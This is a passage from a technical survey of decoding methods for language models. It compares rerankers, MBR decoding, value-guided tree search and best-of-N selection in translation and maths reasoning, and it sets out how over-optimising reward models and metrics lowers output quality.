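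- The single-metric reranker picks the candidate with the highest score from COMET-QE, a metric that judges a translation from the source sentence alone.
- The tuned reranker uses a weighted sum of four such metrics and the log-probability. Its weights maximise COMET, which also uses a reference, on separate sentences.
- MBR decoding uses COMET as the utility and, to save computation, only 50 candidates.
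- The two-stage method makes a shortlist with the tuned reranker and applies MBR decoding to it.

Professional translators rated 300 sentences for each dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. The large models were trained on more than 20 million sentence pairs, and the small ones on just over 200,000.

| Method | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
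| Beam search, width 5 | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Single-metric reranker | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Two-stage method | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

The two rerankers chose from the same candidates, yet their ratings differ by 0.14 to 0.42 points, which is direct evidence that the score matters. A new score can also lower the ratings. On all four datasets, the single-metric reranker received lower ratings than beam search, even though its output scored higher on COMET, which is closely related to the metric it maximised.

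The comparison with log-probability is less direct because the baseline comes from a separate beam search and is not the most probable candidate in the pool. This probably matters little for the small models, whose candidates also came from beam search. Fernandes and colleagues chose a beam width of 5 because wider beams were no better, so the most probable candidate in the pool would be unlikely to beat the baseline. The significant gains of 0.11 to 0.22 points from the last three methods are therefore probably due to the new scores.

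For the large models, the candidates came from top-p sampling, so these comparisons can't show whether the gains came from the objective or from the search. The gains were also smaller, and only the two-stage method's gain for Russian was significant. The results for Russian were more favourable in a second evaluation, in which linguists marked individual errors. Beam search scored 79.8 out of 100, the tuned reranker 86.0 and the two-stage method 86.8.

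The same study shows that even with a good score, the results depend on the candidates. With plain samples as candidates, every method did much worse than beam search in most cases. With candidates from beam search or top-p sampling, the same methods had much higher COMET scores than the baseline. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) notes that the quality of the candidate pool limits any method that only selects from it.

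### Searching for a high metric score

Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, varied both the objective and the search. One objective was BLEU, which needs a reference translation that isn't available during decoding. Another was Multilingual BERTScore, a version of BERTScore that compares the translation with the source sentence, so the decoder can compute it for any finished translation.

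For partial translations, the decoder needs a value network. Leblond and colleagues trained one for each metric in three steps.

1. Train an ordinary translation model.
2. Translate every training sentence with greedy search, and score each result with the metric.
3. Train a network with two outputs. One imitates the original model's next-token probabilities, and the other predicts the final score from the source sentence and each partial translation.

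Value-guided beam search then ranks a partial translation of t tokens by

(1 − w) × (log p)/t + w × v,

where v is the predicted score and w its weight. (The formula in the paper puts the weight on log-probability, but the results fit this version.)

Monte Carlo tree search uses the same network to explore further ahead before it commits to each token.

1. Start from the text so far and follow the most promising branch. The choice balances high predicted scores against a bonus for tokens that the model considers probable and the search has rarely tried.
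2. Add one new continuation at the end of that branch and predict its score.
3. Use the prediction to update the scores of the earlier tokens on the branch.
4. After a fixed number of repetitions, choose the next token from the results.

With up to 50 network evaluations per token, the English–French results were as follows:

| Decoder | BLEU | Multilingual BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 38.70 | 84.22 |
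| Beam search, width 4 | 39.24 | 84.48 |
| Value-guided beam search | 39.33 | 85.80 |
| Tree search with predicted scores | 39.12 | 86.31 |
| Best-of-N by the metric itself | – | 86.12 |

Each value-guided result comes from a network trained for the metric in that column. Guidance clearly raised Multilingual BERTScore but hardly changed BLEU, and beam search had the best BLEU score on English–German.

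The value network had as much trouble predicting BLEU for complete translations as for partial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.111 for complete translations and 0.112 for partial ones, so the difficulty was in judging translation quality. When the network was also given the reference, its error for complete translations fell to 0.002. Tree search on English–German scored 27.47 BLEU with the best realistic value network and 38.52 with one given the reference. A real decoder has no access to the reference, but the difference shows how much the same search algorithm can gain from better guidance.

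Leblond and colleagues also kept each objective fixed and increased the amount of search. These are the English–French results by the number of network evaluations per token:

| Decoder | Measure | 1 | 10 | 50 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | BLEU | 38.16 | 38.95 | 38.67 | 38.45 |
| Tree search with predicted BLEU | BLEU | 38.16 | 38.96 | 38.95 | 37.70 |
| Beam search | Multilingual BERTScore | 84.22 | 84.36 | 84.46 | 84.49 |
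| Best-of-N by the metric itself | Multilingual BERTScore | 82.94 | 85.35 | 86.12 | 86.90 |

Increasing the number of evaluations from 10 to 300 raised Multilingual BERTScore by 0.13 points when beam search maximised log-probability and by 1.55 points when best-of-N maximised the metric itself. This is strong evidence that search matters once the decoder can measure its target accurately. When the measure was inaccurate, as with predicted BLEU, more search eventually lowered quality, just as wide beams do with log-probability.

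Changing w in value-guided beam search changes the objective but not the search method. Multilingual BERTScore rose from 84.41 at w = 0 to 85.55 at w = 0.95, then fell to 79.30 at w = 1, where log-probability had no influence. The value network had learned to score only greedy translations, so it probably could not detect nonsense. Even a small weight on log-probability kept the search among texts that the network could score reliably.

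These results don't show that the translations with a higher Multilingual BERTScore were better. Human translations scored only 82.83, less than the output of greedy search, and word-for-word translations seemed to score higher. In a further test, tree search combined the original translation model with a separate value network for this metric. Compared with beam search, this raised BLEU from 39.24 to 40.31 for English–French but lowered it from 27.75 to 27.17 for English–German.

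### Different scores for one pool of answers

Experiments on reasoning problems often use a fixed pool of answers, because it is easy to draw several and compare ways of choosing one. Choosing by probability has had mixed results in these experiments.

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, add the log-probability of the reasoning to that of the final answer, which the model scores after a short extra instruction. The reasoning is usually much longer, so the sum is close to the log-probability of the whole output. On MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows:

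| Answers in the pool | Majority vote | Log-probability score | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.3% | 53.3% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 50.1% | 53.9% | 82.2% |

The larger pool contained a correct answer much more often, but the log-probability score was hardly better at selecting it. With Qwen3-8B, the score beat voting by only about a point.

Voting may have been a weak baseline here, since with 6 answers it did worse than greedy search. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, used the same Llama model on a larger set of similar problems. Voting scored 58.6% with 8 answers and 63.4% with 64, against 48.0% for greedy search. Selection by their confidence score, which measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform, reached only 54.6% and 56.7%. In a separate test, selection by average log-probability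 stopped improving after about 16 answers, even though Kang and colleagues had first removed those without a recognisable final answer.

One reason may be that these scores reflect fluency as well as sound reasoning. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, drew ten answers per problem, then computed confidence scores for each reasoning step without showing the model the question or the earlier steps. The selected answers' average accuracy fell only from 51.8% to 49.4% with Qwen3-8B and from 32.0% to 28.4% with a Llama model. But on MATH500, accuracy with the Llama model fell from 46.2% to 36.4%, so the scores contain some information about how the steps fit together.

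The way a decoder uses a score matters too. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly resamples the pool of answers, finds the one with the highest reward each time, and returns the final answer that wins most often. With the same reward model, this beat ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 settings. Combining scores can also help. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), the best method on most benchmarks discarded the answers the model was most uncertain about, then held a vote weighted by reward among the rest.

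But an outside judge is not always better than probability. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) compared ways of selecting answers from a shared pool for 198 GPQA questions. Selection using an 8-billion-parameter model's log-probabilities for the answer options was right 17.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for majority vote and 6.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model acting as the judge.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) provides the most informative comparison. It applies several selectors to the same eight answers for each of 126 causal reasoning problems, over repeated runs. Selecting by a language-model judge gave a correct answer 27.4% of the time, by the model's own confidence 30.1%, by a reward model 30.5%, and by a program that checks answers symbolically 42.1%. Replacing confidence with the reward model made almost no difference, while replacing it with the checker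 added 12 points. Changing the objective helps only if the new score identifies good answers more reliably.

At least one of the eight answers was correct in 51.8% of the pools. A perfect selector could therefore score 21.7 points higher than selecting by the model's confidence and 9.7 points higher than selecting with the checker. In the other 48.2% of the pools, every answer was wrong, so only a better search or a better model could help.

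## Whether the substitute objectives are better aligned

A defender of MAP decoding can object that metrics and reward models are also imperfect measures of what people want, so a decoder that maximises them will favour outputs whose scores are too high. This risk is real, but its size depends on the kind of errors in the score and the number of candidates the decoder compares.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

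Suppose each output's score is its true quality plus an error. The highest of N scores is usually due partly to high quality and partly to a large positive error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output with score s as

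E[quality | score = s] = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and error each have a variance of 1, half of a high score is error on average. The best-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 3.55 but an average quality of 1.77. Choosing by a score without error would give an average quality of 2.51.

In this case, more samples still improve quality, but by less than the score indicates. Quality can fall if the score greatly overrates some bad outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but a score of 10, higher than any ordinary output is likely to get.

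| N | Average top score without the blind spot | Average quality without the blind spot | Average quality with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

The chance that the overrated output is among the samples is 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000. If it is among them, the decoder returns it.

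MAP decoding fails in much the same way, because empty translations are very rare among samples but have the highest score. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer sequence probability, but it does mean that anyone who proposes a new score has to show how far a decoder can maximise it before quality falls.

### Metric bias in MBR decoding

MBR decoding averages a metric over many samples, which protects against some errors but not against the metric's own preferences. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 translations of each sentence in 14 translation directions. They then applied MBR decoding with one metric at a time and scored the results with all the metrics. These are some of the averages, and higher is better:

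| Decoder | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET22 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| MBR with chrF | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

On every metric, the translations chosen with that metric scored highest. Using XCOMET-XXL as the utility raised the XCOMET-XXL score by 7.6 points but lowered the other three scores.

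Researchers often try to avoid this bias by evaluating with a different metric from the one used for decoding. Kovacs and colleagues tested this practice by having human raters mark the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language directions. Choosing translations with a single metric generally gave no improvement over greedy search. In four cases the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics scored them significantly better.

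This conflicts with the expert ratings from 2021, in which MBR decoding with BLEURT beat beam search. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the older gains came mostly from fluency, which newer models already have. On Chinese–English user reviews, MBR decoding with the metric MetricX lowered the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics led to a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock.

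Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 translations by each metric, then returned the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination mixed neural metrics with simpler ones that count shared words or characters. Raters found its translations significantly better overall than those from greedy search, and it was the best system in five of the six translation directions. The evidence is limited because only one person rated each translation and all the translations came from one model.

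A likely reason for the improvement is that different metrics overrate different translations. In the normal example above, averaging four scores with independent errors would raise the quality of the best of 100 outputs from 1.77 to 2.24. If all four scores had the same errors, averaging would not improve quality at all. Real metrics fall between these two cases. They share some errors because developers train many of them on similar data.

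Language models acting as judges have the same problem. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used two such judges as the utility in tests on Chinese–English translation. The chosen translations scored better with the judge that selected them but worse on every metric designed for translation. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the gains Wu and colleagues found on chatbot requests, where one language model chose the answers and another evaluated them.

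When the organisers of the 2025 translation competition released their automatic scores, they warned that the scores may favour systems that use MBR decoding or rerank their outputs with a metric, and said that human ratings would decide the official ranking (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects outputs with one metric, evaluates them with several others, and adds human ratings for English–Japanese. Given what Kovacs and colleagues found, the human ratings are the more important safeguard against this bias.

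### How reward and quality come apart

Measuring the same effect for reward models would take an enormous number of human ratings. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its "gold" scores to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the labels. They then used a proxy to choose answers and checked the gold scores of those answers.

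For best-of-N by reward, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(a − bd), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

R is the improvement over a single sample, KL is the divergence from the model's distribution, and a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The improvement peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and returns to zero at d = 4, but only after about 24 million samples.

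Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The proxies' errors were not simply independent normal noise, because with such noise the gold score would have kept rising instead of eventually falling.

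A newer study asks how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting with normally distributed rewards, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Below log M, allowing more divergence helps. Above it, the data contain too little information to make use of the extra freedom. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

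They tested the dependence on M by training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For each proxy, they found the best N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A formula based on log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A formula proportional to M explained only 57.1%. More data therefore delays over-optimisation, but with strongly diminishing returns.

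Both studies measure agreement with another reward model. These measurements miss any mistake that the gold model shares with its proxies, so quality for human readers could peak earlier than the studies report.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline by separating two effects of N. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the model's own samples, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Up to constant factors, and once N is large enough, the shortfall of best-of-N compared with a better way of answering is at most

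C log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how rarely the model produces good answers. If 5% of a model's answers are right, C is 20 when the model is compared with a decoder that keeps only those answers. The first term falls as N grows because the samples are more likely to include a good answer.

The second term rises because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as probable as it was under the model. An output that turns up once in 1,000 samples contributes almost nothing to ε, however badly the reward model misjudges it, yet best-of-100 can return it almost 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow with √N on some problems, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof.

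Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Their theorem allows steady improvement, although they describe the rise and fall as inevitable.

Their remedy is to stop at the turning point. An algorithm called HedgeTune calculates where that is from a set of answers scored by both the reward model and a more trustworthy judge, which may be too slow for everyday use. HedgeTune can tune N itself or the λ of soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). Raising λ helps as long as the higher-reward answers among those it currently favours are also truly better. The same covariance condition determines whether sharpening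 the power distribution helps, with log-probability in place of reward.

In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the reward model's ranking for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. But the calibration needs trustworthy scores, and using one setting for all prompts may favor high-scoring answers too weakly on some prompts and too strongly on others.

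### Staying close to the model

Other methods limit how far the reward can pull the output away from what the model normally writes, so that drawing more samples becomes safer. Huang and colleagues propose to sample from

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with a reward below c are never returned, and above c the weight grows in a straight line. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β) instead, which grows much faster. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential could make an output up to 22,000 times as probable as before. The straight line could make it at most 11 times as probable, so an overrated output that occurs once in 1,000 samples would appear about 1% of the time at most.

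The decoder works in three steps.

1. Draw N answers and find the c for which their average weight is 1.
2. Go through the answers in turn and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first one accepted, or an extra sample if none is.

Once N is large enough, drawing more samples only makes the result follow q more closely. β alone determines how strong the selection is. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee for a reward model of a given accuracy. Best-of-N generally can't match that guarantee at any N.

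The practical gain depended on the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ordinary best-of-N chose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini. With the smallest of four reward models, it lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-N was very slightly ahead.

Regularised best-of-N, the combination of reward and MBR decoding from Jinnai and colleagues, returns

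ŷ = argmax over y of [r(x, y) + β × (1/N) Σ_n u(y, y⁽ⁿ⁾)],

where the candidates are the N samples themselves and the second term is the MBR score. With β = 0 this is best-of-N by reward, and as β grows it approaches MBR decoding. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and an average similarity of 0.3 to the samples, B has 1.8 and 0.7, and C has 1.0 and 0.8. The decoder returns A if β is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 8, and C if it is higher. B gives up a little reward to be much more typical.

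They proved that the MBR term measures the Wasserstein distance between an output and the samples as a whole. In a test with 128 answers per prompt, an answer's MBR score had a correlation of −0.85 with its distance from the centre of the samples, compared with only 0.08 for its log-probability. The MBR correlation is strong partly because the score and the distance use the same text vectors. Still, the result helps explain why log-probability was the weaker safeguard in their experiments.

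The benefit was largest with many samples and weak reward models. When the reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons with error-free labels, regularised best-of-N only matched ordinary best-of-N. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 across reward models and datasets, although ten prompts were enough to find a good value. Stronger reward models scored the answers in the main evaluation, so the results don't directly show that people would prefer the regularised method's answers.

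The MBR term is slow to compute when N is large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead train a small network on typical answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its squared error can serve as a penalty on the reward. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

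| Test | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the only test whose training problems the network had seen. On the two harder tests, the results were best without the reward model. In an example from GSM8K, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably in part because the solution ignored the required answer format. Some of the gain may therefore come from formatting rather than better reasoning.

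All these methods aim for a high reward or utility and use the model's probabilities to check that an output resembles what the model often writes. They give no special preference to the most probable output.

Guarding against reward model errors by staying close to a model's typical answers also has drawbacks. Yu and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative, because it treats unusual answers alike whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. If a model usually makes the same mistake, staying close to its typical answers favours that mistake, as majority voting does. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given divergence than stopping the training early.

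### Rewards that a program can check

Over-optimisation is a smaller problem when a program can test the output. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N selection by reward fell between its peak and 512 samples, even though a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer. With a checker that recognised right answers perfectly, accuracy would have kept improving.

Real checkers make mistakes, but a pass-or-fail test limits the damage. Suppose each program that a model writes is correct with probability q, and is wrong but still passes the unit tests with probability f. If the decoder returns the first program that passes, the chance that it returns a correct one is

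q/(q + f) × [1 − (1 − q − f)^N].

The chance of selecting a correct program never falls as the number of samples grows. If 10% of samples are correct and 2% are wrong but pass the test, that chance rises from 10% with one sample to 60% with ten and levels off at 83%. Selection by a learned reward can keep moving towards the reward's worst errors because the reward ranks every answer, whereas this test treats all passing programs alike.

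The tests are still least reliable on hard problems, where the user most needs them. With q = 0.1% and the same f, the chance of picking a correct program levels off at about 5%, because nearly every program that passes is wrong. Ranking the passing programs with a learned score could also bring the original problem back.

Even a perfect checker covers only what someone has specified. Unit tests may leave out unusual inputs, and they usually don't measure whether code is readable or secure. A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, and Huang and colleagues expect their method to have a clearer advantage over best-of-N when the evaluation also judges proofs. A proof checker verifies every step, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question. For translations, advice and stories, no program can check everything readers want, so decoders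 still depend on learned scores or human judgement.
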